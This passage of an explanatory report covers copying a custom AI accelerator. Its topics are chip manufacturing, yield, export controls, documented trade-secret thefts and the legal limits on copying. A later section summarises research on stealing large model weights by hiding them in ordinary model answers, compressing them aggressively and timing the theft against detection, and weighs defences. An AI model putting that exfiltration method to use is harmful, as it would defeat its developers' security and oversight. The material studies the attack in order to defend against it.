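Even with a complete and correct design for version C's accelerator, the rival still has to find a factory that will make the chip. The finished chip may need special memory and packaging, and the device's software has to run on it.

### Foundries, masks and lead times

The rival first needs a foundry that offers a suitable process node. Many foundries offer 28 nanometres, but only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and a few others can make chips at around 5 nanometres. Hardly any company could build its own factory instead. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* gives that price for a plant that processes 50,000 wafers a month. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.)

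The rival then has to redo the layout with the foundry's standard cells and design rules, which set limits such as the smallest gap between two wires. Using the original maker's foundry would save much of this work, but that foundry has the original layout on file and might recognise the copy.

The rival then needs masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. If the first chips have a fault, the rival has to correct the layout, pay for new masks for at least some layers, and wait for another batch. This can take years. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) estimates that Intel began preparing masks for Ice Lake, a server processor, in early 2018 and tested the first chips late that year. Intel then needed many revisions and didn't launch the chip until April 2021, even though it was working from its own design in its own factory. A small accelerator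 is much simpler than a server processor, but the rival would understand it less well than its original designers.

Production is slow even when nothing goes wrong. The research group Epoch AI assumes a delay of five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it.

### Costs

Foundries don't publish their prices, so outsiders rely on leaks and estimates. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) reports a price of $30,000 for one of TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers. Shilov's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (2026) reports that Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, plans to charge about $20,000 for a similar wafer in 2027. Wafers at older nodes such as 28 nanometres are far cheaper.

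Design costs are even less certain. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) put the cost of developing a large 2-nanometre chip at $725 million. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives a partial breakdown: about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking that the design works before manufacture). TrendForce cites supply-chain sources for exactly the same total, so its figure may not be independent.

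Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* cites a 2018 IBS estimate of $542.2 million for a 5-nanometre chip, and points out that if this were accurate, only two or three such chips would be in production. The estimate assumes a company with no designs to reuse, and is probably too high for most projects. A rival with a recovered netlist would avoid some of the design work, but would still have to pay for a new layout, verification and masks.

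These costs are the same however many chips the rival makes. If they came to $50 million, they would add $500 to the cost of each of 100,000 chips, but only $5 to each of 10 million. Copying a custom chip therefore makes little sense for a product that sells in small numbers.

### Yield

Some of the chips on every wafer don't work. A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can break a wire or join two, and a larger chip is more likely to contain such a defect. If defects land at random, the yield is

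Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of defects per chip, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none.

A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, holds about 640 chips of 1 square centimetre or 64 chips of 8 square centimetres. At $20,000 per wafer, the results are:

| Chip area | Defects per cm² | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafer cost per working chip |
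|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 579 | $35 |
| 1 cm² | 0.5 | 61% | 388 | $52 |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 29 | $700 |
| 8 cm² | 0.5 | 2% | 1 | $17,000 |

With the dirtier process, the small chip costs 1.5 times as much and the large one about 25 times as much. So a rival with a mediocre factory could still make a small accelerator for a speaker or camera, but probably not a copy of the largest data-centre chips.

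The formula somewhat underestimates the share of working chips. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched for the same average number of defects. Designers also include spare circuits. Nvidia, for example, sells its H100 data-centre chip with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on, so a defect in one of the other 12 does no harm.

Designers can also split a large chip into smaller dies and join them in one package. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, seems to have reduced its die size to improve yield. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because Huawei now depends more on SMIC, China's largest foundry, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. If the process left 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yield would be 3.6% for the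 larger die and 13.5% for the smaller one.

### Memory, packaging and testing

Large AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and placed right beside the processor. Only a few companies make it, and in November 2026 TechInsights reported that one of them, SK hynix, had sold its whole output through 2029. A rival with a perfect copy of a data-centre chip might therefore be unable to get the memory it needs.

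Version C should not have this problem. To generate a token, a language model has to read nearly all its weights, so a 0.5 GB model that produces 20 tokens per second reads about 10 GB per second. Ordinary phone memory is fast enough for that. For comparison, the best version of the Ascend 950 reads 4,000 GB per second.

In a package with HBM, the dies sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires that connect them. Assembly has its own yield. If a package has ten dies and each attaches correctly 99% of the time, about 10% of packages will fail, and each failure wastes nine good dies along with the bad one.

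The factory also has to find the faulty chips. It usually feeds known patterns of bits through the scan chains and compares the output with the correct results. A rival with the netlist can use software to generate new test patterns. These tests identify faulty chips, but someone still has to work out whether the cause is the design, the masks or a machine in the factory.

### Software for the new chip

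An accelerator needs a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, and a library of routines for common operations. If the rival's chip behaves exactly like the original, it can run the original's software. If the rival had to change the design to suit another foundry, some of that software may fail. A rival that designs its own accelerator has to write the compiler and library itself.

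Nvidia has been improving its software, CUDA, since 2007, while Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

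### Knowledge that no document records

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but haven't written down, sometimes because they can't. A technician might know from experience that a polishing machine removes too little material just after a pad change, or which of two alarms usually means trouble. A rival with the design and even the process recipe wouldn't have this knowledge.

If tacit knowledge matters, a copier should struggle even with good documents, and hiring experienced people should help. But a copier can also struggle because it lacks machines, materials or money. Three well-documented attempts to copy foreign technology give some idea of how much each factor matters.

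### Soviet copies of IBM computers

In 1964, IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to clone it instead of continuing with their own designs. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), they wanted proven designs that suited mass production, and planned to have 35,000 Ryad copies in use by 1980. The first prototypes appeared in 1971 and production started in 1972, eight years after IBM's announcement.

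According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), the Soviet circuit schematics were at first identical to those of the 7400 series from Texas Instruments, an American chipmaker. But Soviet factories had trouble producing the chips. One transistor in the circuit tended to saturate, which made it slow to switch off. American factories solved this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, but that required techniques the Soviet factories apparently hadn't mastered. Soviet engineers instead added another transistor, which appears in later schematics. The CIA judged Soviet manufacturing techniques to be five to seven years behind.

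IBM's microcode, the lowest level of its software, was also practically useless on the copies because their components ran at different speeds, so the developers had to write their own. They adapted IBM's operating systems, but Western experts judged that this took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. The CIA blamed the slow progress on many small hardware differences, low morale among programmers who found the work tedious, and inexperience in combining and testing large programs, which is hard to learn from documents.

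Published documents could even mislead engineers. The Soviet designers of one model, the ES-1050, used 12-layer circuit boards, while American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar boards. The CIA suspected that the Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards but hadn't heard that American engineers were losing enthusiasm for them because so many came out faulty. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or didn't work at all, for long periods after installation.

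East Germany did better with its ES-1040, which ran an unmodified IBM operating system and was somewhat faster than the nearest IBM model, though that model was several years older. East German engineers had more experience with precision manufacturing but also better access to Western technology, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference.

The project produced a large family of useful computers, and the bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of them. The CIA concluded that IBM's technical information, both public and secret, had helped more than studying IBM's machines. But copying didn't close the gap with the West. The CIA put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected the bloc to be using the equivalent of early-1970s Western models in the late 1980s. The CIA based its assessment partly on incomplete information, and many of its explanations are guesses.

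### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

In 2022, TechInsights took apart a Bitcoin-mining computer called MinerVa and found a chip that SMIC had apparently made at 7 nanometres. SMIC's most advanced node until then had been 14 nanometres. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reports that SMIC's process has many similarities to TSMC's 7-nanometre process and that SMIC took two years to move from 14 to 7 nanometres. The miner was on sale by April 2021, according to Asia Times, about three years after TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres.

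PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs* reports that TechInsights' first impression of SMIC's 7nm process was that it was "a close copy" of TSMC's. TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying its technology. But similar structures don't prove how SMIC arrived at them. Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that TechInsights can identify a chip's materials, shapes and dimensions, but not the machines that made it. SMIC could have used stolen information, hired experienced engineers, studied TSMC's chips, or solved the same physical problems in similar ways.

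SMIC did this without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns than the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A DUV machine can still make such patterns by multipatterning, in which the factory prints widely spaced lines and then adds more lines between them. Each extra step costs money and may not line up with the previous one.

The result was a real but limited achievement. Abt expected SMIC's production capacity to be very small. eeNews Europe's *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* argued that the process was closer to 10 nanometres than 7. A mining chip is also fairly easy to start with, because it repeats one small calculation many times and needs little memory. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* called the chip a possible step towards a true 7-nanometre process with smaller memory cells.

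SMIC now mass-produces chips on a process with 113 million transistors per square millimetre, which Epoch AI classes as equivalent to 5 to 7 nanometres. That is denser than the 7-nanometre process Asia Times had called the limit of DUV. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million transistors in the same area.

### The Chinese EUV prototype

EUV machines are much harder to copy than a chip process. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, for about $250 million each. They produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and focus it with mirrors that take months to make. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

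Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. According to two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. They used parts from older ASML machines and components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The prototype was much larger than ASML's machines and produced EUV light, but it hadn't made a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics, because the team couldn't get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

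The same sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former employees. Their claim is the best evidence for tacit knowledge in the three cases, although it comes from people close to the project and nobody can check it. The project also tries to build up such knowledge by having about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of lithography machines. A camera films each desk, and graduates who succeed get a bonus.

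ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV did not reach commercial products until 2019. The Chinese government wants its EUV project to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV is possible.

The machine had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines use hundreds of watts. Printing a pattern takes a fixed amount of light energy, so all else being equal, a 15-watt source would need 20 times as long as a 300-watt one. Experts interviewed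 in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said that China had announced an older type of lithography machine years earlier, and that he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

China has moved faster with DUV. In July 2026, it began producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind, as Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That forecast could still be right, because James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, which may not count as commercial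 scale.

### Chinese AI chips in late 2026

Huawei designed its Ascend chips itself rather than cloning Nvidia's, so they show how well a rival can do with a functional equivalent. In a number format common in AI, the Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips would have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

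Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before US restrictions took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, while half would use slower memory that is easier to get. The chips with slower memory would be a version of the Ascend 950 designed for reading a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. A teardown of Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, also found foreign parts, with processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

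Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, calculated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that it held about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page had raised its estimate to 1,475,000 H100s, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

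These chips can nevertheless run a good commercial model. On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports DeepSeek's performance figures in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The first token typically appears after 277 milliseconds, and each user then gets about 138 tokens per second. The average request contains about 98,000 tokens, but the system has already processed and saved 97.2% of them, so it processes only about 2,800 new ones.

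DeepSeek wrote much of the software that made this possible. According to Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek couldn't otherwise get in sufficient numbers, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful. They consider Huawei's software mature, while Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek's figures show that expert engineers can make Ascend run one model well, but not that it works as well for training, where DeepSeek's earlier attempt failed, or for less skilled customers.

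### What export controls have done

Export controls are laws that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2022 introduced broad controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them.

One view is that the controls hold China back. Reuters' sources said the controls had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against loosening the controls. It calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than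 its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that Huawei couldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, since a hundredfold increase from nearly 4% would put Huawei well ahead of Nvidia's current output.

Others argue that the controls have sped up China's independent designs. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* calls the blockade a catalyst for the EUV project. China began aggressively recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, a year after the pressure on the Netherlands started. Shortages also give Chinese AI companies that might otherwise have bought from Nvidia a reason to improve Huawei's software, as DeepSeek has done. But some of this work would have happened anyway. Abt notes that SMIC had been developing its 7-nanometre process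 for many years, and China had invested heavily in chips.

Both views can be true, because controls can reduce China's production now while increasing its investment in later production. So far the first effect is much easier to measure. The second would become visible in the early 2030s if Chinese factories had their own EUV machines by then, but that still wouldn't show how quickly China would have built them without the controls.

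The effect of the controls on version C depends mainly on the process node. A Chinese rival could have a 28-nanometre accelerator made in China, since immersion DUV machines can print features of that size in a single exposure. For a 5-nanometre chip, it would need SMIC's most advanced process and have to compete with Huawei for capacity. A rival in a country that the controls don't cover could apply to TSMC or Samsung.

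## Theft of design files, process secrets and model weights

A rival that gets hold of the maker's own files can skip much of the work described so far:

| Stolen file | Work it saves the rival | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Board layout and bill of materials | Transcribing the schematic, choosing parts, laying out the board | Chips, firmware and model |
| Chip source code (RTL) | Photographing the silicon, recovering the netlist, working out what the gates do | A new layout, memory blocks and analog circuits for its own foundry |
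| Chip layout | Recovering the netlist and, at the original foundry, physical design | A foundry willing to make the chip |
| Process recipe | Some of the experiments needed to develop a process | Machines, materials and experienced staff |
| Firmware source code and signing keys | Finding bugs that get around secure boot | Compatible hardware |
| Weight file | Training, distillation or extraction from a device | A program that can run the model, and enough computing power |

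A netlist recovered from photographs of a large accelerator could have hundreds of wrong connections, while a stolen copy of the original has no transcription errors. Source code is even more useful than a netlist because it includes the names and comments the engineers wrote, and software can synthesise it again for another foundry's cells. The engineers' test programs would also save money, because verification is a large part of the cost of designing a chip.

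A process recipe is less complete because it leaves out the technicians' tacit knowledge. A rival that already runs a similar factory could learn a lot from the recipe, but one without a factory would gain almost nothing.

A stolen weight file works as well as the original. For version A, theft is the only way for the rival to get an exact copy of the main model. For version C, the maker's 16-bit original would be more useful than the 4-bit file in the device, because the rival could more easily adapt it to an accelerator already on sale and do without the custom chip.

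### Insiders, suppliers, intruders and recruiters

An insider already has permission to open the files. Suppliers also receive files legitimately: the board assembler gets the board layout, the foundry gets the chip layout, and a cloud company may host the weights. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a design house or foundry could also alter a chip so that it leaks the weights of models run on it.

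Outsiders can steal designs by breaking into a company's network. In 2023, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that hackers had spent more than two years inside the network of the chipmaker NXP, looking for chip designs. NXP said it had suffered no material damage. Stolen signing keys can be useful even without designs. After hackers broke into Nvidia in 2022, criminals used two of its signing certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's software.

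A rival can also get tacit knowledge by recruiting people who have it, as China's EUV project did with former ASML engineers.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI chips

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied internal documents to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he put their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives more than 2,000 pages, which may include only pages containing trade secrets.

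The documents described Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

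Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents weren't legally trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria refused him a new trial in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

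In August, however, Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, when the uploads had already ended.

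*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Other insiders have received much longer sentences. The Justice Department reports that Chenguang Gong, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company developing missile-detection technology, was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

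In October, the United States imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and denied that the country's AI achievements had anything to do with stolen secrets.

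Zhisuan seems to have gained money more than technology. MiraclePlus gave it seed funding for a stake after Ding applied, claiming experience with Google's internal systems, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Ding argued in court that he never managed to disclose the secrets, Courthouse News reports. The court described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

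Neither the prosecutors nor the State Department described a working chip or supercomputer built from the documents. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) mentions chip blueprints, but the Justice Department lists information about architecture and functionality, not finished layouts. A company with such documents would still have to design its own accelerator, but it could avoid many mistakes.

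### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. One of them, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chip-manufacturing machines. According to the prosecutors, he got former colleagues to give him confidential information so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's 2-nanometre business. The prosecutors sought prison sentences of 14 years for Chen and 9 and 7 years for the other two. In December 2025, they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft.

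By the prosecutors' account, the aim was to sell machines to TSMC rather than copy its chips. A machine supplier can use a few process details that would do little to help a rival without a factory. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and that its own investigation had found no evidence that the information had reached third parties.

The case also shows that such theft isn't confined to China. The Straits Times' *Here’s the thing about chip espionage* (2026) argues that the members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains, want to protect their secrets from China but also compete fiercely and spy on one another.

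### The reports about Nvidia's chief executive

On 8 November 2026, Nvidia said its board was opening an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *NVIDIA is investigating reports that CEO Jensen Huang was the target* (MacDonald, 2026) attributes the reports to The New York Times and the Financial Times, which linked Huang to a woman suspected of being a spy.

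According to The Straits Times, Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe company secrets or national security were compromised, and China calls the reports baseless. Huang supports the investigation and remains chief executive during it (KQED's *Nvidia Investigating Reports That CEO Jensen Huang Was Targeted by Chinese Intelligence* (2026)). Nobody has publicly identified a stolen file, so the case is not yet a documented theft.

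Even a successful operation against a chief executive might yield little that a factory could use. A chief executive knows about future products, customers and supply agreements, but would have little reason to carry chip layouts. For a country short of AI chips, information about who can buy them could be more useful than a design it can't manufacture.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024, the US research organisation RAND proposed five security levels (SL) for companies that hold valuable model weights. It defined each level by the attackers that a company's defences should probably stop:

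| Level | Attackers | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
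| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, and a company that fails to block any one of them is still vulnerable. RAND concluded that SL5 wasn't yet achievable and would require help from governments. Ding was a single insider, so he resembles the attackers that SL3 should stop, although he took documents rather than weights.

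Most public information about AI companies' defences comes from the companies themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protection for its Claude Opus 4 model, with more than 100 security controls. It didn't claim that the controls would stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, which puts the standard below SL4. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities, but a recommended level doesn't show how well the company has protected its models.

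### Why large models are slow to steal

A thief can copy a chip's source code out of a company's network in seconds. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so copying them out unnoticed may take much longer, which gives the company time to spot the theft.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how long. They imagined an intruder who has already reached the unencrypted weights on a server that answers customers' requests. The company inspects outgoing traffic and limits it to what customers need, so the intruder has to hide the weights in ordinary answers to accounts under its control. The theft then takes T days:

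T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. If the company has a chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, the intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)ᵀ.

The group assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, which makes 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 terabytes. It assumed up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to 10%. If each account receives 240,000 bits of text a day, the intruder can take 4.8 billion bits a day and needs 6,000 days for the whole model. Compressing it to 1/32 of its size reduces this to 188 days. With the group's assumed detection chance of 0.1% per day, the formulas give:

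| What customers receive | Full-size model | Chance of success | Compressed to 1/32 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | 99.98% |

These figures depend heavily on guesses. If the company had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the intruder's chance of stealing the compressed model from a text service would fall from 83% to 15%. The assumed number of accounts is also very high. Anthropic reported one reseller network that ran about 20,000 false accounts at once. With that many, every theft in the table would take ten times as long.

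Size protects small models much less than large ones. Version B's model has only 4 billion bits, which would take less than a day to steal at the text-only rate, even without further compression.

### How far a thief can compress a model

Companies normally compress a model only as far as it can still run quickly and accurately. A thief can compress it much further, then repair it with more training. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries in a small table, then trained the model again after decompressing it.

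They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. At 1.15 bits per weight, its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%, while a network with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training. The repair used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. The group calls this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At 0.58 bits, or about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%.

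The times in the table are based on even stronger compression, so the thief would probably get a noticeably worse model. With 14-fold compression, the text-only theft would take about 430 days instead of 188.

A model with 7 billion weights lost more accuracy, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, but the group repaired it with only 50 million tokens. The group also suggested that a 70-billion-weight model could shrink 160-fold, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test whether the compressed model still worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress, so the danger may be greater for the models that companies most want to protect.

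### Protecting the weights on a server

The most direct defence is to limit outgoing traffic. Brown and colleagues also recommend separating the language model from the servers that produce images and voice. Its server then needs to send only text, which in their example increases the time to steal the full-size model from 5.9 days to 6,000 days. The company has to enforce the limit on equipment that the intruder doesn't control. Anthropic included outbound limits in its 2025 controls, but hasn't shown that they have stopped a theft.

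The group tested three ways of protecting the weights. One of them, training a model to be harder to compress, increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%, which would add 6 to 19 days to the 188 days in the text-only example.

The second defence changes the weights regularly without changing what the model does. Suppose the model uses two numbers only through their product, and on Monday they are 6 and 2. The company could change them to 2 and 6 on Tuesday, and the product would still be 12. A thief who copied the first number on Monday and the second on Tuesday would have 6 and 6, whose product is 36. But a thief who gets both numbers from the same day can calculate the unchanging product and use it to undo the changes. Brown and colleagues recovered a useful layer this way with little computation, although recovering a whole model was much harder.

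The third is a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the group could still read the full 128-bit message after further training. A watermark can help the company find the server that leaked and prove where the model came from, but it doesn't stop the theft. The group considers it effective but didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. Strong compression might also damage it.

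Confidential computing is designed to keep intruders from reaching the unencrypted weights. The server decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, and a separate system releases the key only after checking which software is running there. As on a device, software bugs and physical attacks can still expose the weights. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from such environments on modern servers using equipment costing less than $1,000.

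### Controlling access, documents and suppliers

Most of these methods don't help with chip designs, which are small files that engineers have to read. A company can limit how many people see them. If 1,000 employees can open a file and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. With 50 employees, it is about 5%. The 0.1% is invented and real leaks aren't independent, but the number of people with access clearly matters. Tight limits also make engineering harder, because engineers often solve problems by reading each other's work. For the most sensitive files, a company can require two people to approve every copy.

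Monitoring has had mixed results. TSMC said its routine monitoring had uncovered the unauthorised activity in the 2-nanometre case. Google also detected Ding's copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. That helped to convict him, but he had been uploading documents to his own account for about a year and could still download them in December 2023.

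A company can also give each recipient a slightly different version of a document. Two possible wordings in each of ten places give 1,024 versions, so the company can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Marks in the wording would survive the kind of copying Ding did, whereas a hidden label in the original file might not. Two recipients can find the differences by comparing their copies, so catching people who work together takes more marks and special codes. On a schematic, the company could vary the positions of symbols without changing the circuit. These marks would survive a scan but disappear when a rival converts the drawing to a netlist, so the company would need to find the leaked drawing to trace the leak.

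Suppliers should receive only the files they need for their part of the job. The maker of version C could send the chip layout to the foundry and the board files to the assembler, then load the encrypted model in-house. Neither supplier would then have everything needed to copy the device. The schematic is harder to restrict, because assemblers, test engineers and repairers may all need it.

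## What the law lets a rival copy

Whether a rival may use a fact about a device depends largely on how it learned that fact. Suppose one company buys the device in a shop and takes it apart, while another gets a scan of the schematic, marked "confidential", from one of the maker's employees, and both end up with the same netlist. Trade secret law usually lets the first company use the netlist but can stop the second, although other rights can stop both.

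| Right | What it can cover | Copying from a purchased device | Independent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Schematic, chip source code, process recipe, weights | Usually lawful | Lawful |
| Copyright | The drawing, firmware, chip source code | Lawful for ideas and functions, not for the code itself | Lawful |
| Patent | Inventions in the circuit, the chip or a method | Unlawful | Unlawful |
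| Chip-layout right | The geometry of a chip | Lawful for analysis and an original redesign | Lawful |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agreed | Depends on the terms | Usually lawful |

### The purchased device and the leaked scan

The main US law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. They don't include reverse engineering or independent derivation, so the buyer doesn't violate the Act by reverse-engineering the device.

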